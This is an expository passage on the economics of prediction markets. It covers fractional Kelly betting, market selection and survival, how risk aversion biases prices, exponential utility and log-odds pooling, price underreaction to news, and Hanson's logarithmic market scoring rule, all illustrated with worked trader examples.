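Kelly's formula assumes that the bettor's probability is right. Many bettors who doubt their probabilities, or who dislike large swings in wealth, stake only a fixed fraction of the amount the formula gives, which is called *fractional Kelly* betting. *KellyBench* (2026) gives the example of the professional gambler Bill Benter, who used this method to reduce the damage from errors in his estimates.

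Beygelzimer and colleagues found a neat interpretation of this habit. A trader who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is

λp + (1 − λ)m

which is a compromise between the trader's own belief and the price. This can be a sensible way to form an opinion. For example, if a trader's belief comes from 20 past trials and she thinks the market has seen 80, Bayes' rule can justify setting λ at 0.2. They also cite an online sports forecasting contest in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7 percent of the participants.

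When traders bet different fractions λ of the Kelly amount, the price is still an average of their beliefs, but each trader's weight is λ times their wealth. If Ada bets half the Kelly amount, she counts as if she had $10, and the price drops from 0.51 to 0.46 even though her belief is still 0.95. An observer who sees only her trades can't tell whether she is a cautious trader with that belief or a full Kelly bettor whose belief is closer to the price.

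Caution also changes how the market learns. In a simulation with λ set at 0.2 for everyone, wealth stayed more evenly spread than it would have under Bayes' rule, and the price never settled. Instead, it followed a weighted frequency in which each outcome counted about 4 percent less than the one after it. Gradually giving less weight to old outcomes is a disadvantage if conditions stay the same, but may be an advantage if they change.

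### Who survives in other markets

Few real traders follow Kelly's rule, but economists have long argued that markets favour accurate traders anyway. In 1964 Paul Cootner suggested that people who forecast stock prices better than average would accumulate money, so their forecasts would have more influence on prices and move them towards true values. Blume and Easley, who began to examine this idea formally in the 1980s, call it the *market selection hypothesis*.

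Their main early result, from 1992, supports it only in part. According to the summary in Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of wealth end up with all the money. If no trader maximizes it, the richest traders need not be the most accurate.

Sandroni himself let traders choose how much to save and how much to spend. He found that among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to *complete markets*, in which traders can buy claims on every possible state of the world at every date. There, survival depends only on beliefs and patience. If the events are independent and have the same probabilities each time, the trader with the highest *survival index*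 outlasts everyone whose index is lower:

survival index = log β − Σₛ ρₛ log(ρₛ/pₛ)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the value she places on consumption one period from now relative to consumption today. The true probability of state s is ρₛ, and pₛ is her probability for it. The sum, known as *relative entropy*, is her average log loss per event minus the average she would have if she knew the true probabilities. The index combines this measure of accuracy, which also governs Kelly bettors' wealth, with the discount factor, which measures her willingness to save.

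Attitudes to risk don't determine which traders survive in a complete market, because traders there give up consumption in futures they think unlikely in exchange for more in futures they think likely. Suppose Ann and Bill are equally patient, and events keep turning out as Ann expected. At the best plan for each, the ratio of Bill's marginal utility to Ann's is proportional to the probability she gave to the actual history divided by the probability he gave to it. That ratio grows without limit. Ann's marginal utility can't fall to zero, since the economy's resources are bounded, so Bill's must rise to infinity, and his consumption must shrink to nothing. His utility function affects how quickly this happens but not whether it does. The argument assumes that a trader's marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero, which excludes risk-neutral traders, whose marginal utility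 is constant.

Patience can make up for poor forecasts. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.85. Another thinks the probability is 0.8 and has a discount factor of 0.95. The first trader's index is −0.163 and the second's is −0.156, so the less accurate trader ends up with all the wealth and the price goes to 80 cents.

If traders can't bet on everything they disagree about, an accurate trader's share of wealth can shrink towards zero even if he is as patient as the others. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley construct an economy in which two equally patient traders buy an asset from a third. The first correctly believes that each dollar invested will return $2, while the second always expects $3 and therefore saves more. The accurate trader's share of the pair's wealth falls from a half at the first date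 to about 17 percent by the fifth and 3 percent by the tenth, and keeps falling towards zero. He can't use the only available asset to bet against the other's mistake. In a more elaborate version of the economy, where traders could buy claims on each state separately, the optimist's share would shrink towards zero instead. Blume and Easley concede that the example is contrived, but it shows that selection depends on which bets the market offers. Attitudes to risk can also matter again in complete markets if total resources grow or shrink without limit.

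A simulated market can avoid the problem of saving, because its traders have nothing to spend money on. This makes it closer to the 1992 case, in which everyone saves at the same rate. The rule for sizing bets then becomes important, because accurate traders who size their bets badly can lose to less accurate traders who size them well.

Traders who learn must also learn fast enough. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare them by *regret*, which is the log of the wealth a trader would have had under the best fixed investment rule, chosen in hindsight, minus the log of the wealth she has. The difference between two traders' regrets determines the ratio of their wealth, much as the difference between log losses did above. A trader therefore survives only if her regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant. This is stricter than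 the usual standard in computer science, where a learning algorithm succeeds if its average regret per round goes to zero. Such an algorithm's total regret can still grow without limit, so it can lose its entire share of the market to a Bayesian who considers a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, because the Bayesian's total regret stays bounded.

Easley and colleagues prove that if the truth is not among the Bayesian's hypotheses, any algorithm with vanishing average regret will drive the Bayesian out of the market, however close the best hypothesis is to the truth. So Bayesian reasoning is not in itself an advantage in a market, and which learner wins depends on what each of them knew at the start.

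### Errors that selection leaves in the price

Selection can bring the price no closer to the truth than the most accurate trader's belief. Consider two equally rich Kelly bettors who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.6. One always believes the probability is 0.3, and the other always believes it is 0.8, so the price starts at 55 cents. The 0.8 bettor has the lower log loss and owns all the money in the long run, so the price settles at 80 cents, which is further from the truth than where it started. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes the general problem, which is that by selecting the most accurate trader, a market loses any accuracy it gained from opposite biases cancelling out.

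In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues used the same two traders to show how cautious betting can preserve that balance. When both traders bet 1 percent of the Kelly amount, both survived in simulations and the average long-run price was close to 0.6. The less accurate trader survives because a fractional bettor partly follows the price. With λ at 0.2 and the price near 0.8, the trader who believes 0.3 bets as if the probability were 0.70. That is closer to the truth than 0.8, so this trader starts winning money back.

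Kets and colleagues conjectured that the average price approaches the true probability as bets become very small. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, solved the two-trader case and found that, for bets of ordinary size, the average price generally differs from the true probability and is sometimes further from it than one trader's belief. When both traders survive, the price keeps moving between their beliefs and repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to each. The published version (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2019) adds that, when error is measured by relative entropy, the average price approximates the true probability better than either trader's belief.

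Full Kelly bettors can also keep a price unsettled if they are equally accurate. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that when several traders tie for the highest survival index, the price can keep moving among their beliefs forever. For instance, if the true probability is 0.5 and two traders believe 0.3 and 0.7, each repeatedly ends up with nearly all the money after a lucky run. The price then spends long periods near 30 cents and near 70 cents, although neither trader has learned anything.

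Selection is also slow when traders are nearly equally good. If the true probability is 0.50 and two equally rich traders believe 0.50 and 0.52, the first takes about 2,900 events on average to become ten times as rich as the second. And the evidence can go out of date. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cyd bet by Kelly's rule on 100 events that each have a 10 percent chance of happening. Cyd's belief is exactly right, so Cyd ends up with almost all the money. If the chance then jumps to 95 percent and the three keep their old beliefs, it takes about 44 more events for Ben to catch up with Cyd, and nearly 800 for Ada to overtake Ben. The loss bound holds throughout, because it compares the market with the single trader with the best record over all the events, and no single trader did well both before and after the change.

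All of this assumes that questions get settled, but traders who keep trading can profit earlier, when others revise their opinions. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy 2026) extends the Kelly market to traders who already hold shares. The price is still a weighted average of their beliefs, but each trader's weight is now the current market value of their holdings. In the paper's example, Bob and Alice have $50 each and bet on a basketball game. Bob gives the home team an 80 percent chance and Alice gives it 50 percent, so the price is 65 cents. After the first quarter, Bob lowers his estimate to 50 percent, the price falls to 50 cents, and his holdings are worth only $45. By the start of the last quarter they agree again, at 80 percent, and Bob has lost $9.45 whether or not the home team wins.

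Beuoy treats the transfer as a gain in Alice's credibility, which is reasonable if both forecasters respond sensibly to the game. But Alice gained because Bob repeatedly moved to a view she already held, and she would have gained just as much if they had both been wrong. Until a question pays out, a trader can profit from correctly predicting other traders' opinions.

When a reasoner uses a market to price mathematical statements, each proof or refutation moves money towards the traders who gave the right answer more probability. If most of the settled statements concern digits of pi, the richest traders will be those who price digits well. They will also have the most influence on the price of an unproved conjecture, even though their success with digits may be no evidence that they can price it well.

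## Traders with other attitudes to risk, and how prices respond to news

Ada, Ben and Cyd set a price of 60 cents when they are risk-neutral and 51 cents when they bet by Kelly's rule. Both attitudes belong to one family of utility functions:

u(w) = w^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ)

The number θ measures how much a trader dislikes risk. At θ = 0 she is risk-neutral, and at θ = 1 the logarithm replaces the formula. Economists call this family *constant relative risk aversion*, because the fraction of her wealth a trader stakes on a given bet doesn't depend on how rich she is. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz used it to answer Manski, who had shown how far a price can be from the mean belief when traders are risk-neutral.

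A trader with belief p buys or sells until her fair price equals the market price m. Her marginal utility is w^(−θ), so the formula for a fair price gives

w₁/w₀ = [ (p/(1 − p)) / (m/(1 − m)) ]^(1/θ)

where w₁ is her wealth if the event happens and w₀ her wealth if it doesn't. The bracket divides her odds by the market's. A Kelly bettor makes the ratio of her two wealths equal to that number. A trader with θ = 2 takes its square root, which is a more cautious position, and one with θ = 1/2 squares it.

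| θ | Price set by Ada, Ben and Cyd |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.600 |
| 1/2 | 0.534 |
| 1 (Kelly) | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.507 |

For any θ above 1, the price stays between 50 and 52 cents. Attitudes to risk matter little here, even though the three traders disagree strongly, because their wealth-weighted average belief is close to one half.

Attitudes to risk matter much more for unlikely events. Suppose three equally rich traders give an event probabilities of 1, 1 and 13 percent, which average 5 percent. If they are Kelly bettors, they set a price of 5 cents. Risk-neutral traders set it at 13 cents, because the most optimistic trader has more than enough money to hold it there alone. Extremely cautious traders set it at about 2.4 cents.

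### How close the price comes to the mean belief

Gjerstad, like Wolfers and Zitzewitz, assumes that beliefs are unrelated to wealth and that all traders have the same utility function, take the price as given and don't learn from it. Under these assumptions, the price equals the mean belief if the traders are Kelly bettors. Gjerstad proved that when beliefs are spread symmetrically around their mean, the price lies between the mean and 50 cents if θ is zero or between 1/2 and 1. If θ is above 1, the price is further from 50 cents than the mean is. His calculations suggest that the price also lies between the mean and 50 cents when θ is between 0 and 1/2.

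Gjerstad measured the gap between the price and the mean belief for several distributions of beliefs. When beliefs are spread almost evenly between 0.4 and 1, the mean is 0.70 and risk-neutral traders set a price of about 62.5 cents. He then tried distributions with a hump in the middle, and values of θ from 0.68 to 0.97, a range other economists had estimated from data. The price was within 0.8 cents of the mean in every one of these cases. He considers single-humped distributions more plausible than those that produce Manski's widest limits, in which traders form two camps with nobody in between.

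Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried more utility functions and got similar results. When beliefs covered a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within one point of the mean belief, except when traders were risk-neutral. Doubling the range widened the gap. The gap was very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents and largest near zero and a dollar, although part of the effect at the extremes comes from the way they cut off beliefs at 0 and 1. The price stays close to the mean because most traders' demand is nearly a straight-line function of belief when their beliefs are within 10 or 20 points of the price. When the price equals the mean, buying by traders with beliefs above it therefore roughly balances selling by traders with beliefs below it.

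The size of the gap depends on how widely real beliefs are spread, and evidence is scarce. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a share in George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62 percent of the public thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz worked out which distributions of belief fit both numbers, assuming that traders had the same spread of beliefs as the public. The implied mean belief was between 54 and 59 percent under every combination of utility function and distribution they tried, but this was an easy test because the gap is usually small when the price is near 50 cents.

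They also used a contest in which people stated a probability of victory for every game of the American football season, with about 1,320 entries per game. Market prices were close to the contestants' mean belief. Where the two differed, the price was further from 50 cents, which best fits traders with θ of about 5. In a survey about the stock market, where opinions varied more widely, a θ of 1 or 2 fitted best. Wolfers and Zitzewitz say that this is not a robust way to measure attitudes to risk. The football contestants were also not the market's traders. And a market that pools separate pieces of evidence should produce prices more extreme than the average belief, whatever its traders' attitudes to risk.

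Mantovani and Filippin ran a more direct test in laboratory markets. They measured each person's attitude to risk in a separate task, then put cautious people together in some groups and bolder people in others. In theory, prices in the cautious groups should have been further from 50, but the two kinds of group did not differ significantly.

### Which attitudes make unlikely outcomes too expensive

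If the mean belief is accurate, a bias towards 50 cents is the favourite-longshot bias seen at racetracks, which economists have often attributed to bettors who enjoy risk. Gjerstad's result shows that risk-averse bettors can produce the bias too.

He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, found that when traders have equal wealth and the same utility function, the price equals the mean belief for every distribution of beliefs if and only if utility is logarithmic. For any other utility function, a trader's demand is a curved function of her belief, so the demands of traders on opposite sides of the mean don't always balance. If beliefs are distributed symmetrically around one half, the price is 50 cents for every utility function that yields a single equilibrium, because the event and its opposite are then interchangeable.

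The direction of the bias depends on two properties of the utility function. *Absolute risk aversion*, A = −u″/u′, measures how strongly a trader avoids a bet of a given size in dollars. *Absolute prudence*, P = −u‴/u″, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes her want to save. For symmetric distributions of belief, the price shows the favourite-longshot bias when P is greater than 2A and the reverse bias when P is less than 2A. With constant relative risk aversion, A is θ/w and P is (θ + 1)/w, so the bias changes direction at θ = 1, which agrees with Gjerstad.

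The symmetry condition is necessary. An earlier version of the paper, He and Treich (2012), *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy*, has an example in which three quarters of the traders give an event a probability of 0.1 and the rest give it 0.9, for a mean belief of 0.30. If the result held without symmetry, the price with θ = 1/2 would be biased upwards from 30 cents towards 50 cents, but it is 27 cents.

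In another of their examples, two traders have beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 and a quadratic utility function, which makes people more averse to risk as they get richer. Supply equals demand at about 24 cents, at 50 cents and at 76 cents, so there is no single price to interpret. The traders' beliefs, wealth and preferences don't determine which of these prices the market will reach. He and Treich show that there can't be more than one such price if traders' absolute risk aversion falls or stays the same as they get richer.

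### Exponential utility and the average of log-odds

The case in which it stays exactly the same is *exponential utility*:

u(w) = −e^(−w/t)

Here t is the trader's *risk tolerance*, in dollars. A trader with a tolerance of $10 is indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss that would win her $10 or lose her $4.90, whether she has $100 or $1 million.

If she holds x shares, she will be x dollars richer if the event happens than if it doesn't, so the ratio of her marginal utilities, u′(w₁)/u′(w₀), is e^(−x/t). The odds of her fair price are therefore her own odds multiplied by e^(−x/t). Setting them equal to the market's odds and taking logarithms gives her demand:

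x = t × [ log(p/(1 − p)) − log(m/(1 − m)) ]

The logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, is zero at a probability of one half, positive above it and negative below. Purchases and sales must cancel out across traders, so

log(m/(1 − m)) = Σ tᵢ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) / Σ tᵢ

The log-odds of the price are the average of the traders' log-odds, weighted by risk tolerance. For Ada, Ben and Cyd the log-odds are 2.94, 0.85 and −2.20. If all three have the same tolerance, the average is 0.53, so the price is 63.0 cents. With a tolerance of $10 each, Ada buys 24 shares, Ben buys 3 and Cyd sells 27.

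Most of the difference between this price and the Kelly market's 51 cents arises because Ada now has the same weight as each of the others. If tolerances were proportional to budgets, the price would be 51.2 cents.

In *Representing Aggregate Belief Through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, Pennock and Wellman (1997) proposed such markets as a way of combining the opinions of experts or computer programs. Statisticians already knew the average of log-odds as the *logarithmic opinion pool*, but critics complained that nobody could say what its weights meant. In the market, each trader's weight is their share of the total risk tolerance. Pennock and Wellman also showed that, in betting on a single event, the group behaves like one trader whose belief is the market price and whose risk tolerance is the sum of everyone's.

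This explains where the weights come from, but it doesn't make them good weights, because a trader who tolerates a lot of risk may know nothing. In an example from He and Treich's working paper, two traders assign an event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The price is 25 cents if the first trader is three times as tolerant of risk as the second, and 75 cents if the second is three times as tolerant as the first.

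The exponential market also responds strongly to extreme beliefs. When Ben's belief rises from 0.70 to 0.99, the price rises from 63 to 86 cents. After the same change, the price is 63 cents in the Kelly market and 60 in the risk-neutral one. If Ben became completely certain, he would buy without limit at any price below a dollar, whereas a Kelly bettor who is certain still affects the price only in proportion to her money.

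This price is easier to relate to pooled information than the earlier ones. If the three traders' evidence is independent, the pooled probability is 0.83, from odds of 133 to 27. Averaging the three traders' log-odds is the same as taking the cube root of the product of their odds, so the odds of the 63-cent price are the cube root of 133/27. An observer who knew the number of traders, and knew that they had equal risk tolerances and independent evidence, could cube the odds of the price to recover 0.83. Without that knowledge, the observer can't tell how far to adjust the price.

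Wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so a trader with a good record gains no influence. Suppose two traders agree that two events are unrelated, but one gives each event a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. The price of each event is 50 cents if the traders are equally rich Kelly bettors, and also if they have exponential utility and equal risk tolerances. When the first event happens, the price of the second rises to 82 cents in the Kelly market, because the trader who expected the first now has nine tenths of the money. In the exponential market, the price of the second stays at 50 cents.

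The better response depends on whether forecasting the first event well is evidence of skill at forecasting the second. The exponential price keeps the events unrelated, as both traders believe they are. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman proved a general version of this for networks of related events. The Kelly price of the second event gives more weight to the beliefs of the trader who forecast the first event better.

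When an event has more than two possible outcomes, the exponential price can differ from a probability on which everyone agrees, a problem described in He and Treich's working paper. In a three-horse race, for example, two equally risk-tolerant traders might both give the first horse a 50 percent chance, while one gives the second horse 5 percent and the third 45, and the other gives them 45 and 5. If the traders can bet only on whether the first horse wins, a bet on it costs 50 cents. If they can also bet on each of the other two, it costs 62.5 cents. In that case each trader bets heavily on a different rival, so an extra dollar is worth less to each of them, on average, if the first horse loses. Because the price of an outcome depends on which other bets the market offers, a reasoner that prices thousands of related sentences would have to take those bets into account.

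### When everyone hears the same news

So far the traders' beliefs have stayed fixed. In *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) asked how the price changes when all traders receive the same evidence and agree about what it means. Suppose a report is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the report should double each trader's odds, raising Ada's belief from 0.95 to 0.974, Ben's from 0.70 to 0.824 and Cyd's from 0.10 to 0.182.

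The table compares two markets, one that opens without the report and one that opens just after it. The traders start with the same money in both.

| Traders | Price without the report | Price with the report | Bayes' rule applied to the first price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, fixed budgets | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| Kelly bettors | 0.510 | 0.597 | 0.676 |
| Exponential utility, equal tolerances | 0.630 | 0.773 | 0.773 |

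All three traders follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the price follows it only in the last row. In the first row, the price doesn't respond to the news at all.

This happens because a higher price changes how many shares each trader can afford to buy or sell. Suppose the Kelly market opened at 67.6 cents. Without the report, Ada and Ben bought 35 and 30 shares at 51 cents. At the higher price they would want only about 27 each, even though they are more confident than before, because each share puts more of their money at risk. Cyd risks less on each share sold at the higher price, and would want to sell 90 shares instead of 66. Offers to sell would exceed offers to buy by about 36 shares, so the price has to fall to 59.7 cents for the two sides to balance.

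With fixed budgets the effect is stronger. At 75 cents, Ada and Ben's $60 would buy 80 "yes" shares, while Cyd's $40 would buy 160 "no" shares at 25 cents each. In a large market, the price can rise only if some of the people betting on "no" change sides. So before the report, the trader who is indifferent at the new price was more doubtful about the event than the trader who was indifferent at the old one. In this three-person market, Cyd's belief is still far below 60 cents, so nobody changes sides and the price stays at 60 cents.

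With exponential utility, a trader's demand doesn't depend on wealth. Everyone's log-odds rise by log 2, about 0.69. If the log-odds of the price rise by the same amount, the difference between each trader's log-odds and the price's is unchanged, so each trader wants the same number of shares as before.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this underreaction occurs whenever traders disagree at the start, hold no outside stakes and become less averse to risk as they get richer, which is probably true of most people. If traders become more averse to risk as they get richer, prices can overreact. If the traders all start with the same belief, the price follows Bayes' rule whatever their attitude to risk. The more they disagree, the less a fixed-budget market responds. When risk-neutral traders' initial beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the log-odds of the price move only half as far as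 Bayes' rule requires. Evidence that favors the event by 2 to 1 then raises the price from 50 cents to 58.6 cents instead of 66.7 cents.

This underreaction is another explanation for the favourite-longshot bias. In that evenly spread market, evidence strong enough to raise the price to 90 cents would make an observer who started at even odds 98.8 percent sure. Events priced at 90 cents would therefore happen more than nine times in ten, if the observer's starting point was right. Earlier explanations, such as Ali's, had to assume that the median or average bettor was correct about the chances, but Ottaviani and Sørensen's needs no such assumption. Their earlier paper *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (2009) found the same underreaction among traders with limited budgets who draw rational conclusions from the price.

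However, exponential utility prevents underreaction only if traders never run out of money. If budgets restrict even some of them, the price underreacts. Giving traders exponential utility is therefore not enough to rule out underreaction in a simulated market with budgets.

### Betting on the evidence

The Kelly market fails, despite its reputation as a Bayesian learner, because its price reflects only part of a Bayesian update. A statistician who treats the traders as rival hypotheses would start with a probability of 0.51 and move to 0.676 after the report. She would update each trader's forecast and also trust Cyd less, because Cyd had thought a favourable report less likely than the others had. In the market that opens after the report, the traders have updated their beliefs but still have $20, $40 and $40, so Cyd's forecast has as much weight as before.

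The second revision happens if the traders can bet on the report before it arrives. Suppose the report will be favourable with probability 2/3 if the event is going to happen and 1/3 if it isn't. Each trader works out the chance of a favourable report from their beliefs about the event, and the Kelly market prices a bet on a favourable report at the wealth-weighted average of those chances, 50.3 cents.

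| Trader | Probability of a favourable report | Money after a favourable report | Belief in the event after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.650 | $25.83 | 0.974 |
| Ben | 0.567 | $45.03 | 0.824 |
| Cyd | 0.367 | $29.14 | 0.182 |

Weighting the new beliefs by the new amounts of money gives a price of 67.6 cents, as Bayes' rule requires. About $11 has moved from Cyd to the other two, which accounts for the missing part of the price's response.

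Bets on the event itself have the same effect if the traders make them before the report. Suppose the three trade at 51 cents and then hear the news. The news doubles everyone's odds but doesn't change their holdings, so the ratio of each trader's marginal utilities stays the same. By the formula for a fair price, the odds implied by each trader's fair price double too. They all agree on 67.6 cents, and nobody wants to trade. At that price, Ada's holdings are worth $25.83, Ben's $45.03 and Cyd's $29.14, the same amounts they would have had after betting on the report.

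Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this holds much more generally. Once traders have completed a first round of trading, later news can move the price by Bayes' rule without any further trades, even in a large market of risk-neutral traders with fixed budgets. With only three such traders, the price after the report is undetermined. Ada and Ben already hold all the "yes" shares and Cyd all the "no" shares, so none of them would want to trade at any price between 18 and 82 cents.

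The first price still affects every later price. If the market opened after one report, at 59.7 cents, the price will respond correctly to the next report but start from too low a level. An outsider who agrees with the 51-cent price and then hears the first report puts the probability at 0.676. If a second report of the same kind is coming, she expects the price to rise to 60.5 cents on average. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that this may explain *momentum*, the tendency of asset prices to keep moving in the direction of their first response to news. They cite a study of betting on the 2002 World Cup, which found that prices responded incompletely to goals and then tended to drift further in the same direction. Another study found no drift during half-time, when no news arrives, as their model predicts.

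When traders have other values of θ, money still moves towards those who predicted well over a long series of events, but not at the rate that Bayes' rule sets. *Price Probabilities* (Massari 2020) treats the resulting prices as learning rules. If one of the traders has the true probabilities, all these rules learn them about equally well. If every trader is wrong, the rules that come from values of θ above 1 are never much worse than Bayes' rule and are sometimes far better, because money moves more slowly and prices don't come to reflect one mistaken trader's beliefs so quickly. Departing from Bayes' rule therefore doesn't always make a market's forecasts worse, but it does make a change in price harder to interpret.

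A reasoner might price an unproved conjecture with a simulated market of Kelly bettors who get fresh budgets each morning. Suppose a computer search overnight turns up evidence that is twice as likely if the conjecture is true. The price rises from 51 to 59.7 cents, and someone who took the change at face value would conclude that the evidence favoured the conjecture by only 1.4 to 1. With risk-neutral traders, the price would not move, and the search would seem to have found nothing. If the Kelly bettors kept their holdings overnight, the same evidence would bring the price to 67.6 cents. The price can also move without any evidence if the programmer changes the traders' budgets or risk tolerance.

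## An automated market maker and traders who learn from the price

In the markets described so far, every trade needs both a buyer and a seller. This is a problem when few people know anything about a question. If Ada knows something about an event and everyone else realizes they know nothing about it, nobody will bet against her, and no price will reflect her information. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) proposed using an automated *market maker*, a program that takes the other side of every trade, with a sponsor covering its losses.

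### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson's best-known design is the *logarithmic market scoring rule*. The market maker keeps count of how many "yes" shares (y) and "no" shares (n) it has sold, and works out its charges from a *cost function*:

C(y, n) = b log(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader who buys shares pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the next tiny fraction of a "yes" share is therefore the slope of C as y increases:

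price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The formula for the "no" price has n in place of y in the numerator, so the two prices always add to $1. The *liquidity parameter* b, a sum of money, determines how much a trade moves the price. If the price is 50 cents and b is $5, buying five shares raises the price to 73 cents. If b is $50, the same purchase raises it only to 52.5 cents.

Under this cost function, a trader who moves the price from m to r makes b log(r/m) if the event happens and b log((1 − r)/(1 − m)) if it doesn't. One of these is a gain and the other a loss. When several people trade in turn, the intermediate prices cancel out of their total profit, so the sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last prices. If the market opens at 50 cents, the sponsor loses at most b log 2, when the price ends at $1 and the event happens, or at $0 and it doesn't. With b at $5 that is $3.47,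 however many people trade. With k outcomes that start at equal prices, the limit is b log k.

Suppose a risk-neutral trader believes the event has probability p. She looks only one step ahead, ignoring how her trade might affect what others do later. As long as the price is below p, another tiny share costs less than she expects it to pay, so she keeps buying until the price reaches p. If the price starts above p, she sells until it falls to p. In terms of the formulas, her expected profit is

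p · b log(r/m) + (1 − p) · b log((1 − r)/(1 − m))

which is largest at r = p, whatever the price was when she arrived.

The table shows what happens if b is $5, the price opens at 50 cents, and Ada, Ben and Cyd trade once each in that order.

| Trader | Price before and after | Shares bought | Profit if "yes" | Profit if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.50 to 0.95 | 14.7 | $3.21 | −$11.51 |
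| Ben | 0.95 to 0.70 | −10.5 | −$1.53 | $8.96 |
| Cyd | 0.70 to 0.10 | −15.2 | −$9.73 | $5.49 |
| Market maker | | 11.0 | $8.05 | −$2.94 |

The final price is 10 cents, which is Cyd's belief. If they trade in the reverse order, it is 95 cents, which is Ada's. So when traders ignore one another's prices, the final price is the belief of whoever traded last, not a combination of all their beliefs.

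Hanson's rule can also cover many related events. A trader can bet on one event on the condition that a second happens, without changing the second event's price, and Hanson showed that only the logarithmic rule has this property. However, thirty yes-or-no events have more than a billion possible combinations, too many for the computers of 2003 to price exactly. If the market maker used approximate prices, a trader who found a pattern in its errors could repeatedly take money from the sponsor. One of Hanson's suggestions was to use several market makers, each pricing a small group of events exactly. Traders could then profit by correcting inconsistencies between them, but only up to the total subsidy. A reasoner that prices mathematical statements has a similar problem, because it often hasn't yet worked out how those statements are related.

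### Budgets and caution

If Ada, Ben and Cyd keep taking turns without learning anything, the price cycles until two of them run out of money. Ada puts the last of her $20 at risk on her second turn, and Cyd reaches the $40 limit on Cyd's fifth. From then on, only Ben can move the price in either direction, and he leaves it at 70 cents. The price also ends at 70 cents if they trade in the reverse order. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar result, in which the price converges to the median belief of risk-neutral traders with limited budgets. But in this example the outcome depends on how the money is divided. If Ada had $1,000, she would outlast the other two and the price would stay at 95 cents.

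A trader with little money may not be able to move the price as far as she would like. With a budget of B dollars, she can raise the price from m to at most 1 − (1 − m)e^(−B/b). If Ada had only $2, she would have to stop at 66 cents. In *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, Devanur, Dudík and colleagues proved that two traders with the same belief can move the price as far as one trader with their combined budget when the market uses the logarithmic rule in the form companies commonly use, with a separate market maker for each question. This is not always true of a rival rule based on squared errors.

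When there are more than two outcomes, a trader with a small budget can move a price away from her own estimate. Suppose bets on three horses each cost 33 cents and b is $5. A trader with 50 cents to lose gives the horses probabilities of 60, 38 and 2 percent. She does best to spend everything on the first horse, which offers the best value. This raises its price to 40 cents and lowers the other two to 30 cents, even though she thinks a bet on the second horse is worth 38 cents. Devanur and colleagues credit Lance Fortnow and Rahul Sami with proving that some combination of prices, beliefs and budgets always has this effect.

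Risk aversion also stops traders from moving the price all the way to their beliefs. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cyd have exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $10 each. If each trades once, the final price is 26 cents in the original order and 88 cents in reverse. If they keep trading, the price settles at 61 cents in either order. This is the average of log-odds from the earlier exponential market, with the market maker counted as a fourth trader whose "belief" is its opening price of 50 cents and whose risk tolerance is b. Yu and colleagues prove that repeated trading removes the effect of order in exponential markets generally. With traders whose relative risk aversion is constant, such as Kelly bettors, the order can still affect the final price, but the effect fades as the number of traders grows.

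### When traders learn from the price

None of these traders changes their opinion in response to the price. When Ben finds the price at 95 cents, he moves it to 70 without asking why anyone would have paid so much. Whether he should ask depends on why he and Ada disagree. They may have the same evidence but interpret it differently, or they may have started with the same opinion and then seen different evidence. Yu and colleagues point out that research on prediction markets has split between these two cases. Most of the models covered so far deal with the first.

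Suppose instead that all three know that they started at even odds and that their evidence is independent, the case in which the pooled probability is 0.83. Ada trades first and moves the price to 95 cents. Ben can work out the strength of her evidence from the price, so he combines it with his own and moves the price to 98 cents. Cyd, who has evidence against the event, then moves the price down to 83 cents. If they trade in the reverse order, the price moves to 10 cents, then 21, then 83. The last trader still sets the price, but now bases it on everyone's evidence.

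If Ben's evidence is part of Ada's, and he knows it, he leaves the price at 95 cents. Cyd then moves it to 68 cents, which is again the right answer. Reaching it requires traders to know a lot about one another. If Ada's 95 percent was only a hunch and Ben mistook it for evidence, he would still raise the price to 98 cents, higher than the belief any of the three started with.

Budgets and caution make prices harder to learn from. With only $2, Ada stops at 66 cents whether she believes 70 percent or 95, so Ben learns only that her belief is at least 66 percent. If she instead has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of $10, she stops at 88 cents, and Ben has to know her tolerance to work out her belief.

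### Why would anyone trade?

Without a market maker, traders who learn from each other may not trade at all. Suppose Ada and Cyd have the same initial opinion and nothing to insure. Ada then receives private information and offers to buy shares from Cyd at 60 cents. She wouldn't make the offer unless her information suggested that the shares were worth more than that. Cyd has reason to refuse, because any gain to Ada would be a loss to Cyd.

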